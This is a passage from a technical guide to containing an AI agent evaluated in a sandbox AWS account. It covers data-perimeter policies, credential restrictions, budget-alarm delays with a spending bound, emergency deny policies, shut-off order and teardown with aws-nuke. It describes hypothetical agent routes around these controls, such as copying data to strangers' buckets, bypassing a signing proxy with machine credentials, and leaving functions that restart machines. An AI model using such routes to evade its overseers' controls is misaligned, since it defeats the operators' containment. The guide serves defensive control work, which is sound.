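RCPs cover only certain services, five when AWS introduced them in November 2024 and more since. They don't restrict service-linked roles or protect resources in the management account. They also leave a gap for copies of virtual disks, which EC2 lets an account share with any other account. The declarative policies described earlier block public sharing but not sharing with one named account, so an SCP should deny `ec2:ModifySnapshotAttribute` and the equivalent requests for machine images and database copies. Services that send email or text messages can also carry data to anyone, and the simplest remedy is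 to leave them off the list of permitted services.

### The data perimeter

AWS calls the combination of these controls a data perimeter. It has three rules:

- Only trusted identities may use the operator's resources and network.
- The operator's identities and network may reach only trusted resources.
- Requests that involve the operator's identities or resources must come from expected networks.

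Each rule needs two controls, because a request can involve the operator in different ways:

| Rule | Controls |
|---|---|
| Trusted identities | An RCP on resources, and endpoint policies on the network |
| Trusted resources | An SCP on identities, and endpoint policies on the network |
| Expected networks | An SCP on identities, and an RCP on resources |

Suppose a principal p sends a request about a resource r from a network n. Let Tₚ, Tᵣ and Tₙ be the sets of trusted identities, trusted resources and expected networks. If at least one of p, r and n belongs to the operator, a complete perimeter allows the request only if

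**p ∈ Tₚ and r ∈ Tᵣ and n ∈ Tₙ**

For the agent with six hours, these sets can be very small. The trusted identities are those in the sandbox account, the operator's roles and the AWS services that act for them. The only trusted resources are those in the account. The expected networks are the container's network and the account's private network.

Data transfers are hardest to stop when only the network belongs to the operator. If an outsider gives the agent credentials for a different AWS account, the agent can use them to write to that account's bucket. The operator's SCPs don't apply to those credentials, and its RCPs don't apply to that bucket. An endpoint policy can block the request, but only if the agent has no other route to AWS.

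A container on an evaluator's laptop normally reaches AWS over the internet, so the perimeter around it is incomplete. An evaluator with confidential task files should run the container in a private network whose only exits are endpoints with narrow policies. That network should be in an operator account separate from the sandbox. Some AWS services have no private endpoint, and if the task needs such a service, the service's address has to go on a firewall's allow-list.

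### One permitted copy and one refused copy

At 11:00 the agent wants a second copy of `results.csv`, which is in the bucket `run-0417-results`. It asks S3 to copy the file to `run-0417-backup`, another bucket in the sandbox account. AWS checks the request like this:

1. The session policy denies access to buckets whose names don't begin with "run-0417-". Both names do, so this Deny doesn't match.
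2. The SCPs deny requests outside the permitted region and writes to other accounts' buckets. This request goes to the permitted region, and the sandbox account owns the destination.
3. The RCP denies access by outsiders. The agent's role belongs to the organization.
4. No other Deny matches, and the agent's role allows it to read the first bucket and write to the second. S3 makes the copy.

Now suppose the agent asks to copy the file to `run-0417-archive`, a stranger's bucket in the same region whose policy lets anyone write to it. The session policy doesn't block this request either, because the stranger chose a matching name. The agent is also allowed to read the original file. But the bucket belongs to another account, so the statement `WriteToOwnBucketsOnly` matches and AWS refuses the copy.

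If the container firewall's allow-list covers all of S3 in that region, the firewall could not have distinguished between these requests. Each time, the agent sends S3 a short encrypted message, and the file's contents never pass through the container.

By default, CloudTrail doesn't log attempts to read or write individual files in S3. The operator has to turn on S3 data events, at extra cost, to record them.

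The agent is allowed to read `results.csv` into its container, and it could still try to send the file out from there. The AWS perimeter therefore doesn't make up for an overly broad allow-list on the container.

### Credentials that work only from one network

The rule about expected networks also limits what a thief can do with a leaked credential. The harness can add this statement to the agent's session policy:

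```json
{
  "Sid": "ContainerAddressOnly",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "NotIpAddress": {
      "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.10/32"
    },
    "Bool": {
      "aws:ViaAWSService": "false"
    }
  }
}
```

The address is the one the container's traffic uses to reach the internet. In the earlier timeline, a finder had 35 minutes to use the credential that the agent published at 12:10. With this statement in place, AWS would refuse the finder's requests from the start, unless the finder shared the container's address. The container should therefore have its own outgoing address, not one shared with a whole office. The second condition exempts requests that an AWS service such as CloudFormation sends on the agent's behalf, because these come from AWS's addresses.

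The statement belongs in the session policy because in agent-boundary it would block the agent's functions and machines. If the container reaches AWS through private endpoints, the operator has to identify the private network by testing `aws:SourceVpc` instead.

The same rule protects against signed links. An agent can sign a link that lets anyone who has it download a file from S3, and AWS treats the download as the agent's request. The RCP on identities would therefore allow the download, but the address condition would block it.

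The credentials of a virtual machine need a different statement, because the operator doesn't know in advance which machines the agent will start. AWS includes in these credentials a record of the private network to which it issued them, and an SCP can compare this with the network a request comes from:

```json
{
  "Sid": "MachineCredentialsInOwnNetwork",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
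  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVPC": "${aws:SourceVpc}"
    },
    "Null": {
      "ec2:SourceInstanceARN": "false"
    },
    "BoolIfExists": {
      "aws:ViaAWSService": "false"
    }
  }
}
```

The `Null` condition limits the statement to credentials that belong to a virtual machine. Credentials that the agent copies from the machine to its own container don't work there. This restriction is especially useful with a signing proxy, which the agent could otherwise bypass with a machine's credentials. A similar statement can check the machine's private address, so that another machine in the same network can't use the credentials.

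AWS can identify a request's source network only if the request arrives through a private endpoint. The statement therefore blocks a machine from using any service for which its network has no endpoint. It doesn't stop the agent from logging in to the machine and sending requests from there.

### Tasks that need packages or web pages

Many ordinary tasks fail without internet access. For example, an agent building a web application may need several hundred packages from public registries such as npm (JavaScript) or PyPI (Python).

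If a trial run has shown which packages the agent needs, the operator can install them on the machine image before the run. A private mirror, such as one in AWS CodeArtifact, is more flexible. It fetches packages from the public registries, and the agent connects only to the mirror. The mirror should belong to an operator account, and the agent should have permission to read packages there but not to publish them.

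Giving an agent direct access to public registries is easier than using a mirror, but riskier. Anyone can publish a package on them, so an agent that obtained an account could use a registry to send data out or distribute harmful code. Packages can also bring in instructions or malicious programs, and a mirror doesn't prevent this unless someone reviews what it fetches.

Web access is harder to restrict because even a request to read a page can send data out. The URL can contain data, and the website's owner can record it. An allow-list of a few documentation sites may be enough for an infrastructure task. For a research task, the operator can provide saved copies of pages, or a search tool that runs outside the container and returns only text. The search tool still sends the agent's queries to a third party, so the operator should log them and limit their length.

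An agent with open web access should have no confidential files or instructions, since the operator has no reliable way to stop it from sending them out. Some evaluators can split the task into two runs. In the first, the agent researches on the web without AWS credentials, and in the second, it builds in the sandbox account without web access. The operator would review the notes passed from the first run to the second. This doesn't work for tasks where the agent has to look up errors as they arise.

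The example agent doesn't need open web access. It can work from a container that reaches only AWS and a package mirror, while VPC Block Public Access keeps its machines off the internet. If the task is to put up a public website, the agent can build the site and test it from another machine in the private network. The evaluator can check the public settings in the configuration, although this would miss a fault that appears only when real visitors connect.

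## Budget alarms, quotas and automatic shut-off

An agent can run up a large bill without sending anything to the internet, so a closed network does little to protect the 200-dollar budget. AWS has alarms that go off after charges reach the billing system, but it has no setting that closes an account at a chosen sum. The operator therefore has to work out how much the agent could spend before an alarm goes off.

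### From a running machine to an alarm

Suppose the example agent starts a machine at 09:20. AWS charges for machines by the second, with a minimum of 60 seconds, so the bill starts growing at once. An alarm needs several more steps:

1. EC2 reports the machine's running time to the billing system, which works out the price.
2. The billing system updates the account's cost data. AWS says that this happens at least once a day, though an answer in AWS re:Post's *how long does aws cost explorer take to update all data* notes that some figures can take more than 24 hours.
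3. AWS Budgets, a service that compares costs with a sum the customer has set, picks up the new data. According to AWS, it updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update.
4. If the total has passed a threshold, Budgets sends an alert or takes an action that the operator has configured.

The first notice about the 09:20 machine could easily arrive after the run ends at 15:00. AWS acknowledges that costs can pass a threshold before Budgets sends a notice. AWS re:Post's *charges exceed budget notifications by multiples* describes a customer whose spending was already several times the budget when the first notice came.

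Occasionally the delay is much longer. In March 2024, a fault held up cost data for nearly four days, according to AWS's confirmation, published by Anodot (2024), a company that monitors cloud costs.

### Alerts and budget actions

The operator should create the budget in the management account. The budget can track the costs of one member account from there, and users of that account can't see it unless they have access to the management account. A budget with custom dates counts whole days in UTC, so the operator can set one for the day of the run but not for just the six hours. The operator should also exclude credits from the calculation, because promotional credits could hide the agent's spending.

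Budgets can send alerts about actual or forecast costs. Forecasts need about five weeks of usage data, so they don't help in a new account. An alert about actual costs goes out only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. Setting several thresholds is worthwhile because someone who misses that email gets no reminder.

Budgets can also trigger actions to limit spending. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* lists three kinds: attaching an IAM policy, attaching an SCP, and stopping particular EC2 or RDS instances. Each can run automatically or wait for a person's approval. Automatic actions are the better choice for an agent that may be working when no one is available to approve them.

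AWS Fundamentals describes a small organization with a monthly budget of 50 dollars for its sandbox accounts. When actual spending reaches 80 percent of the budget, a budget action attaches an SCP with Deny statements. AWS Fundamentals calls this a kill switch, but adds that no AWS feature enforces a spending cap in real time, because the budget data arrives hours late.

Budget actions have some other weaknesses:

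- **They can't stop another account's machines.** From the management account, a budget action can attach an SCP to the sandbox account but can't stop the machines in it. A budget inside the sandbox account could stop them, but the operator has to select the machines, and the agent's machines don't exist yet when the run begins.
- **Auto Scaling undoes them.** If an action stops a machine that belongs to an Auto Scaling group, the group restarts it or launches a replacement. AWS recommends a second action that removes permissions from the role behind the group.
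- **They expire.** When AWS (2020) introduced budget actions, it explained that IAM and SCP actions reset at the start of each budget period. With a daily budget, a function that the agent left behind could regain its permissions at midnight.

### Anomaly detection

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection learns an account's normal spending pattern and reports departures from it, instead of using a fixed threshold. AWS runs it about three times a day on data that can be up to 24 hours old. A new monitor can take another 24 hours to start working, and the system needs 10 days of history to detect anomalies in a service the account has just started using. An empty account has no history, so the example agent could spend its whole budget without the system detecting an anomaly.

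In November 2025, AWS Cost Anomaly Detection began comparing rolling 24-hour periods instead of incomplete calendar days, which speeds up detection (AWS, 2025). Classmethod examined 91 notifications from one account in *I tried testing the improvement of AWS Cost Anomaly Detection's "faster detection"* (2025). Before the change, notifications clustered at certain hours; afterwards, they arrived throughout the day. The sample covered only about ten days after the change and didn't measure the delay between spending and notification. Classmethod also found that immediate notifications work only through Amazon SNS, AWS's messaging service. If the operator enters an email address directly, AWS sends a daily or weekly summary.

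Anomaly detection also excludes products that other companies sell through AWS Marketplace. These products include Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, which an agent could use heavily. A cost budget does count those charges.

### A bound on total spending

The operator can calculate the most an agent could spend before an alarm leads to a complete shut-off. The calculation needs five quantities:

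- T is the threshold, in dollars, that starts the shut-off.
- r is the highest hourly spend that the account permits.
- d₁ is the reporting delay, in hours, between reaching T and the alarm.
- d₂ is the time, in hours, between the alarm and the moment when nothing in the account costs money any more.
- c is the cost of one-call purchases, meaning the reservations and other commitments described earlier.

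**Total spend ≤ T + r(d₁ + d₂) + c**

We can show this by first leaving out the purchases. If spending never reaches T, it stays below the bound. If it reaches T at time t, the alarm goes off by t + d₁ and the last charge ends by t + d₁ + d₂. Spending grows by at most r dollars an hour in that time, so it rises by at most r(d₁ + d₂) above T. The purchases add at most c. If the budget counts them too, the alarm can only go off sooner.

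The result depends on these assumptions:

- r includes every service the agent can use, and prices and quotas do not rise during the run.
- d₁ has a maximum. AWS does not guarantee one, as the delay in March 2024 showed.
- The shut-off reaches everything that costs money, including resources the operator has never heard of.
- The agent cannot change the budget or the shut-off.
- c has a maximum. If an SCP denies all such purchases, c is zero.

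### The bound for the example agent

In the first case, the agent can use only small machines, with the default quota of 5 vCPUs in its one region. Cloudchipr's price comparison page *p5e.48xlarge* lists a machine from the standard families at $10.98 an hour for 128 vCPUs, or 8.6 cents per vCPU. At that rate, five vCPUs cost about 43 cents an hour. This estimate is on the high side, because the small types permitted earlier cost less per vCPU with Linux.

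Suppose the operator also allows one p5.48xlarge, a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* lists it at $55.04 an hour in Virginia, and Cloudchipr's *p5.48xlarge* gives the same price. This raises r to $55.47.

The table uses a threshold of 200 dollars, one hour for the shut-off and no one-call purchases. It leaves out disks and other services.

| | Small machines only | With one large GPU machine |
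|---|---|---|
| Highest hourly spend, r | $0.43 | $55.47 |
| Time to reach 200 dollars | 466 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Bound with a 12-hour reporting delay | $206 | $921 |
| Bound with a 24-hour reporting delay | $211 | $1,587 |

With small machines, the agent can't come close to its budget in six hours. The danger is a forgotten machine, which would take 19 days to reach the threshold. With the GPU machine, the agent can pass 200 dollars well before the run ends and reach nearly eight times that before the shut-off is complete. If Budgets had been waiting for cost data during the four-day fault in 2024, the same machine could have cost about 5,300 dollars.

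A real sandbox usually permits more than a few small machines. The UK government sandbox can cost at most about 250 dollars a day, by its operators' estimate, so its r is about 10.40 dollars an hour. With a 24-hour reporting delay and a 200-dollar threshold, its bound would be about 460 dollars.

An operator can also turn the formula round. To keep the total within a budget B, the threshold must be no higher than

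**T = B − r(d₁ + d₂) − c**

For small machines and the longer delay, this gives a threshold of 189 dollars. For the GPU machine it gives minus 1,187 dollars, so no threshold is low enough. A budget alarm with a total delay of 25 hours can keep spending within 200 dollars only if the account permits spending of less than 8 dollars an hour.

A deadline limits spending better in a short run. If the shut-off starts after H hours, whatever the agent has spent, the total is at most r(H + d₂) + c. For the six-hour run, that is about 3 dollars with small machines and 388 dollars with the GPU machine. To stay within 200 dollars, the operator would have to start shutting the GPU machine down after about 2 hours and 36 minutes. AWS's sandbox product can end the use of an account after a set time or at a set level of spending, according to AWS's *Create temporary sandbox environments with configurable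 security and spend monitoring controls* (2025).

A single purchase request can make all of these figures irrelevant. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* describes reserving GPU machines for a future date, with the reservation fee paid up front. Its example, four p5.48xlarge machines for two days, cost 6,041 dollars in March 2025 and would cost 7,973 dollars at the rate AWS published for the summer of 2026. An agent could commit that sum in one request without starting a machine.

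The operator should use current prices for every calculation. AWS lowered the hourly prices of several GPU machines (*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025), and the Miami Herald reported that some GPU reservations became about 20 percent more expensive on July 1, 2026.

### Lowering the hourly maximum

A quota takes effect at the moment of the request. If a new machine would take the account over its quota, AWS refuses to start it, so there is no delay to multiply by r. Quotas and machine-type limits also work well together. A quota limits the number of vCPUs in a group of machine families, and a type limit affects the price of each one. For groups numbered 1 to n, with quotas q and highest permitted hourly prices per vCPU p, the most that machines can cost is

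**r(machines) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ**

The default quota for the P family of GPU machines is zero, so an operator who wants one p5.48xlarge has to get it raised to 192 vCPUs. The raised quota also allows any other P machine with 192 vCPUs, such as the p6-b200.48xlarge, which costs $113.93 an hour according to Cloudchipr and would raise the bound from $1,587 to about $3,060. Restricting the allowed machine types to the p5.48xlarge prevents this.

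AWS can raise quotas automatically, and customers can request increases. AWS Fundamentals counts 230 EC2 quotas, 224 of them adjustable. An SCP should therefore deny the agent `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` and access to AWS Support, and the operator should check the current quotas before each run.

Spot machines, which AWS sells from spare capacity at a variable price, are easy to forget. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists separate vCPU limits for them, so the agent may be able to run a second set of machines alongside the ordinary ones. Spot machines are not always cheap either, and DoiT's price list has the p5.48xlarge at 16.53 dollars an hour in one part of Virginia and 54.38 dollars in another. The operator should either deny Spot requests or count them at the full price.

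Quotas do little to stop purchases that take a single API call. AWS's *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas* lists a default limit of 20 new machine reservations a month, and any one of them could cost more than 200 dollars. The default for several kinds of GPU reservation is zero, but AWS can raise quotas automatically, so the SCP that blocks purchases is a safer control.

EC2 quotas and machine-type limits also miss several services:

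- **Machine learning.** SageMaker rents out similar machines under its own names and quotas. Holori's *ml.p5.48xlarge* lists one with eight GPUs at 63.30 dollars an hour. An SCP that checks `ec2:InstanceType` does not apply to it.
- **Model calls.** Bedrock charges by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose a model's quota is one million output tokens a minute and the price is 15 dollars per million. The agent could then spend 900 dollars an hour, more than 16 times the cost of the GPU machine.
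- **Functions.** Lambda charges for requests and for memory over time. It limits how many copies can run at once, but a function that keeps calling itself can stay at that limit for hours.
- **Data transfer.** AWS charges for data by the gigabyte, and the main limit is the speed of the machine's connection. A machine that sends one gigabit per second sends 450 gigabytes an hour. At 9 cents a gigabyte, this costs about 40 dollars, nearly a hundred times as much as the small machines. The network controls described earlier therefore also protect the budget.

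For each of these services, the operator should either add its maximum to r or deny the service. If nobody can work out a maximum, the formula gives no bound.

Even a very low r does little to protect third parties. The smallest machine in CloudPriceCheck's *AWS EC2 Pricing (2026)* costs 0.42 cents an hour, so it could run for more than five years on 200 dollars.

### Signals that arrive within minutes

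A request to start a machine appears in the activity log long before the charge shows up on the bill. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail typically delivers logs an average of about five minutes after a request, but this time is not guaranteed.

*How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) reports CloudTrail's delay over a week in the AWS accounts of Cox's security company, Tracebit. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99 percent of events arrived within slightly more than five. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than 10 minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. In a region with very little activity, nearly every event took five minutes. An empty sandbox account also has very little activity, so its operator should expect five minutes rather than the average. The measurements are a few years old and come from one company, but they agree with AWS's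 own figure.

Event rules can be faster. EventBridge, the AWS service that passes events between programs, can compare recorded requests with a pattern and start a program when one matches. This pattern matches requests to launch a new machine or to start a stopped one again:

```json
{
  "source": ["aws.ec2"],
  "detail-type": ["AWS API Call via CloudTrail"],
  "detail": {
    "eventSource": ["ec2.amazonaws.com"],
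    "eventName": ["RunInstances", "StartInstances"]
  }
}
```

Varughese writes in an AWS certification study guide that EventBridge receives these events within seconds. A study guide is weak evidence for such an important delay, but the operator can measure it by starting a cheap machine. The rule works only in its own region and needs an active trail, so an SCP has to protect both the rule and the trail from the agent. The program that the rule starts should be in an operator account.

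That program can keep its own estimate of the bill. When a machine starts, the program looks up the hourly price, and from then on it adds the cost minute by minute. If the estimate passes a threshold, it starts the shut-off without waiting for Budgets. The difference for one p5.48xlarge is large:

| Signal | Delay used | Cost of the GPU machine during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets or anomaly detection | 24 hours | $1,321 |
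| CloudTrail log files | 5 minutes | $4.59 |
| Event rule | 10 seconds | $0.15 |

With a five-minute reporting delay and a ten-minute shut-off, the operator could set the threshold at 186 dollars and still keep the GPU machine within the 200-dollar budget. The estimate covers only charges that begin with a request the rule can match, and a machine that is already running can send any amount of data without another request to AWS. But CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, measures network traffic, function runs and model tokens, and can sound an alarm within minutes. It can also warn the operator when an account approaches its EC2 quotas.

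Rules about permissions need more judgment, because the example agent has good reasons to create roles. Elsharkawy (2026), in *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, studied 207 pairs of policy changes in a real AWS account. The changes in each pair had the same policy and surroundings, but one came with suspicious activity in the log. A scoring model that used the log gave the suspicious change a higher priority in 200 pairs, while a model that used only the policy could not distinguish the two. The correct priorities came from a formula that itself used factors such as the time of the activity, so the result is limited evidence of how well human analysts would agree with the scores, but it does support checking what else an agent was doing when it changed a role.

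GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, automatically searches activity logs, network records and domain-name lookups for signs of misuse, such as a machine contacting a cryptocurrency-mining pool. According to AWS's documentation, notice of a new finding is sent within about five minutes after GuardDuty produces it, and producing it takes additional time. By default, GuardDuty sends notices of repeats of the same finding only every six hours. It is a useful second check for attacks on third parties, but it isn't designed to notice an agent that starts too many legitimate machines.

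### An emergency deny policy

When a signal arrives, the quickest way to limit every identity in the account is to attach an SCP that the operator wrote in advance. Sallai, in *How to completely lock down an AWS account*, recommends a policy that denies every action on every resource. To retain access, the operator can instead copy the end-of-run SCP described earlier, which exempts operator-admin, and remove its time condition.

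One request from the management account attaches it:

```
aws organizations attach-policy \
  --target-id 111122223333 \
  --policy-id p-examplestop
```

The operator should keep one of the account's ten service control policy (SCP) slots free for the shut-off policy. If a program attaches the policy automatically, its role should be able to attach only that policy, and only to sandbox accounts. A program with broader SCP permissions would be a valuable target for the agent.

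Once the policy takes effect, AWS refuses requests from the agent, and from any role it created, to start machines, read files or create roles. Some harmless requests still work, such as checking which identity the agent is using. Sallai writes that existing Lambda functions also stop working, but a function that only contacts an outside website may keep running if it needs no AWS permissions.

The policy does not turn off a running machine, because AWS evaluates SCPs when a principal sends a request to the control plane, and a machine that has already started needs no further permission to run. It continues to use its processors, send packets and cost $55.04 an hour. The programs on it lose access to AWS services but can still reach the internet.

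The emergency policy doesn't restrict service-linked roles either. Auto Scaling uses one to launch machines, so a group the agent created can keep replacing machines while the policy is in force.

A full stop also ruins the evaluation if the alarm was false. An operator can prepare a milder SCP that denies only requests to start machines and other expensive resources, and attach it at a lower threshold. The agent can then finish its work with the resources it already has.

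### The order of shut-off

The order of the steps matters because a resource that the operator stops too early can come back:

1. Stop the harness and the agent's container. The agent can no longer issue commands or receive new credentials.
2. Attach the emergency policy. Revoking the agent's session would leave any other identities it created free to act.
3. Disable everything that can start something else. The operator sets Auto Scaling groups to zero machines, turns off schedules and sets the number of permitted copies of each function to zero.
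4. Stop the machines and databases, beginning with the most expensive. Stopping a machine keeps its disk, which may contain evidence of what the agent did.
5. Cancel what costs money while idle. AWS charges for unused capacity reservations and for the disks of stopped machines, and AWS's *Amazon EC2* price page says the same of idle public addresses. AWS also restarts a stopped RDS database after seven days, so the operator eventually has to delete it.
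6. Search every region again, and check the cost data for the next two days.

The operator should apply the emergency policy before stopping the machines, because stopped machines do not count toward EC2 quotas. If the agent's roles still had their permissions, they could use the freed quota to start new machines. But if a machine is attacking somebody, the operator should first stop it or cut off its network connection, even if a replacement might appear a minute later.

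Steps 3 to 5 are the slowest to do by hand, so they are worth scripting. The operator can rehearse the whole sequence on an account with a few machines, a scheduled function and an Auto Scaling group, and use the measured time as d₂.

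## Deleting everything after a run

The shut-off leaves stopped machines, disks, roles and stored files in the account. Teardown, the deletion of everything the agent created, must remove them before another agent can use the account. No single AWS request empties an account, so operators use programs that look for resources one type at a time.

### How aws-nuke works

Most AWS sandbox systems rely on the open-source program aws-nuke, which works like this:

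1. In each region on the operator's list, it looks up all resources of every type it knows.
2. It takes off the list whatever matches the operator's filters.
3. It sends a deletion request for everything that remains.
4. It waits (five seconds by default, according to aws-nuke's *CLI usage*) and retries the deletions that failed.
5. It stops when everything is gone or when only resources with errors are left, as Debian's *Package* page puts it for an older version.

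The retries are necessary because AWS won't delete a resource that another resource still uses. In a sample log from aws-nuke, the first round began deleting a virtual machine, but the requests to delete a disk, a subnet and the private network failed. If the machine blocks the subnet and the subnet blocks the network, deleting all three takes three rounds. A chain of k resources takes k rounds, provided each deletion finishes before the next round starts. If two firewall groups refer to each other, retrying won't delete either one until the program deletes the rules that connect them.

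aws-nuke could avoid most failed requests by working out the deletion order in advance, but the project lists this feature as unfinished. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) trains agents on Alibaba Cloud's web console and does delete resources in order of dependency, which is easier when the operator's own templates created most of them.

A configuration for the example account could begin like this:

```yaml
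regions:
  - all

blocklist:
  - "999999999999"    # management account

accounts:
  "111122223333":     # sandbox account
    filters:
      IAMRole:
        - type: glob
          value: "operator-*"
      IAMRolePolicyAttachment:
        - type: glob
          value: "operator-* -> *"
```

The second filter keeps the permissions of the operator's roles. Without it, the roles would survive but could no longer do anything. aws-nuke's *Quick start* likewise uses separate filters for the user, the attached policy and the access key to spare a single user. The operator's trail and any other resources the operator has in the account need filters too. A filter by name also spares anything the agent created under a matching name, so SCPs should stop the agent from using the operator's prefix.

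aws-nuke has safety checks to prevent someone from emptying the wrong account. By default, it only lists what it would delete. To delete anything, the operator has to add an option and type the account's alias (a readable name) twice. The program won't run on an account that has no alias or has "prod" in its alias. It also requires a blocklist with at least one account that it must never touch. Automated teardown has to switch off the typed confirmations, which makes the blocklist more important. The agent should not have permission to change the alias, because two of the checks depend on it.

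The project has two versions. The company rebuy-de wrote the original and has since archived it, with the last code change in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Trendshift reproduces a notice telling users to switch to ekristen/aws-nuke, a fork (an independent continuation) now at version 3. CDDO's *Manual Operations* (2026) shows that an older UK government sandbox was still downloading version 2.25.0 of the original in March 2026, though that version will never be updated to delete new types of resources.

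### Innovation Sandbox on AWS

Innovation Sandbox, the AWS sandbox product mentioned earlier, runs aws-nuke as part of a cycle of lending and cleaning accounts. AWS's *Concepts and definitions* calls each temporary allocation of an account a lease. CDDO's *Lease Lifecycle* (2026) follows a lease through the UK government's copy of the product, which moves the account between organizational units with different SCPs:

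| Unit | Accounts in it | Can identities in the account create resources? |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Clean accounts waiting for a user | No |
| Active | Accounts on lease | Yes, in permitted services and regions |
| Frozen | Leases on hold | Yes |
| CleanUp | Accounts under deletion | No |
| Quarantine | Accounts that the product failed to clean | No |

A user requests a lease, and the product or a manager approves it. The product then moves an account from Available to Active and gives the user access. When the lease reaches its deadline or budget, or a manager ends it, the product removes the user's access, moves the account to CleanUp and starts the deletion.

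Freezing an agent's lease may not stop its spending, although AWS says that it preserves work "while preventing additional spend". By CDDO's description, freezing keeps existing resources and relies on the absence of signed-in users, with no SCP to block new resources. A running machine would continue to cost money, and an agent's scheduled function could start another. It is safer to copy out any evidence the operator needs and then end the lease.

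The cleaning runs in CodeBuild, AWS's service for build jobs. *Clean up multiple AWS accounts* (2023), by the consultancy beSharp, also uses CodeBuild, because a Lambda function's 15-minute limit is too short for a large account. In the UK deployment, each run of aws-nuke can last up to 60 minutes and the whole process up to 12 hours.

An account needs more than one successful cleanup pass. AWS's *Account Cleaner components* explains that deletion can create resources, such as database snapshots and logs, which a later pass has to remove. AWS says the default is three successful passes, but CDDO found two in the product's code, so an operator should check the setting. The UK version waits 30 seconds after a successful pass before starting the next. After three failures, it stops and moves the account to Quarantine.

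An administrator then has to find out what went wrong. AWS's *Administrator Guide* says they can fix the problem by hand and restart the cleaning, or eject the account from the pool. They should do this soon, because quarantined accounts may still contain resources that cost money, according to AWS's *Remove resources*.

Extra passes do not find resources of a type that aws-nuke doesn't support. AWS says the current version of Innovation Sandbox therefore validates that the account is clean after the deletion, before returning it to the pool. Administrators can exclude resources from this check, and its value depends on whether it can find resources that aws-nuke can't. An operator can also search CloudTrail for a deletion that matches each request that created a resource.

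### Cutting access before deletion

A program can't empty an account while something in it is still creating resources. In the earlier timeline, the agent made a function at 11:10 that runs every hour. Suppose teardown starts at 15:00 and the function still has its permissions:

- At 15:01, aws-nuke finishes its list of the account's resources.
- At 15:10, the function starts a new machine.
- At 15:20, aws-nuke has deleted everything on its list, including the function, and reports success.

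The machine is still running. A second pass would find it, but an active agent could create something new during every pass.

The SCP on the CleanUp unit stops the function, which would keep running if only the agent's own access were removed. An operator with a simpler setup can use the emergency deny policy from the shut-off, modified to exempt the role that aws-nuke uses. The region restriction also needs to exempt that role.

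The SCP also limits code that the deletion triggers. CloudFormation templates can include custom resources, whose creator supplies a program that runs when someone deletes them. If the agent wrote the template, the deletion may run the agent's own program. The SCP stops that program from creating anything through AWS. The deletion may then fail, and somebody may have to finish it by hand.

### Disposable Cloud Environment and a weekly deletion

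Disposable Cloud Environment (DCE), the open-source tool for lending out accounts, has a simpler cycle. DCE's *Concepts* lists four steps for a reset: mark the lease as inactive, mark the account as not ready, delete its resources, and mark it as ready. A reset starts when the lease expires, when spending exceeds the budget or when someone requests it. Leases last seven days by default, so an evaluator would have to set a six-hour limit explicitly.

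DCE describes a ready account as being like a new one, apart from an IAM role. The four steps don't include revoking existing sessions or checking the result, so operators who use DCE for agents should add both. Innovation Sandbox is the better choice for an agent that may misbehave, because it has a write-blocking SCP, repeated passes and quarantine.

The UK's Ministry of Justice instead deletes resources on a fixed schedule. Its *Auto-nuke and redeploy development environments on weekly basis* describes a job that runs aws-nuke on sandbox accounts every Sunday at 22:00, mainly to remove what developers created by hand. Teams can ask for their environment to be rebuilt from code afterwards or, in exceptional cases, to be left alone. A blocklist keeps the job from running on any production, preproduction or core account.

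A weekly schedule is too slow for the example agent. Its run ends at 15:00 on a Tuesday, 127 hours before the deletion. At the rates used earlier, the small machines would cost about 55 dollars in that time, or about 7,000 dollars with the large GPU machine included. But a schedule doesn't depend on a lease ending correctly, so it is a useful fallback if teardown after a run fails.

### What can survive

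According to its documentation, aws-nuke probably doesn't cover all AWS resources. New services are the most likely to be missing. An answer in AWS re:Post's *We are developing aws labs platform* makes the same point about cloud-nuke, a similar program, and recommends updating it regularly.

DCE reduces this problem with an SCP that permits only about 100 services, all supported by aws-nuke. The UK government sandbox has a similar list. But these lists cover whole services, while aws-nuke supports individual resource types, so an agent can still use a permitted service to create a resource that aws-nuke can't delete. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, says aws-nuke also leaves default and AWS-managed resources in place, so any changes an agent has made to their settings may survive.

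Older aws-nuke configurations list each region by name, and the tool does not scan regions that aren't listed. Version 3 can scan every enabled region, which is the better setting even when an SCP has restricted the agent to one region.

Some resources resist deletion even when the program finds them:

- AWS notes that databases and other resources can have deletion protection, which someone has to switch off first. aws-nuke can do this for some types.
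- AWS also warns that it delays the deletion of Lambda functions attached to a private network. Operators who force functions into a private network to control egress should expect the network itself to take longer to delete.
- Encryption keys in the Key Management Service have a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. Nobody can use the key during this time, but an identity with the right permission can cancel the deletion.
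- S3 Object Lock can prevent anyone, including the root user, from deleting a file before a set date, which may be years away. Backups and disk snapshots have similar locks.

Locks are the worst of these because the operator can't undo the strictest kind. Few tasks need them, so an SCP can deny them from the start:

```json
{
  "Sid": "NoRetentionLocks",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "s3:PutBucketObjectLockConfiguration",
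    "s3:PutObjectRetention",
    "s3:PutObjectLegalHold",
    "backup:PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration",
    "ec2:LockSnapshot"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

Teardown can't remove anything the agent left outside the account, such as a file copied to someone else's bucket, a published package or an account with another company, because the operator has no permission to delete it there. Only egress controls can prevent the agent from leaving such things behind. The logs may show what left, provided the operator keeps them in another account, where aws-nuke can't delete them.

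### Reusing an account or opening a new one

An operator can avoid most leftovers by closing the account after a run and giving the next agent a new one.

| | Clean and reuse | Close and replace |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the next run | Minutes to hours of cleaning | Minutes to open an account, plus setup and any quota requests |
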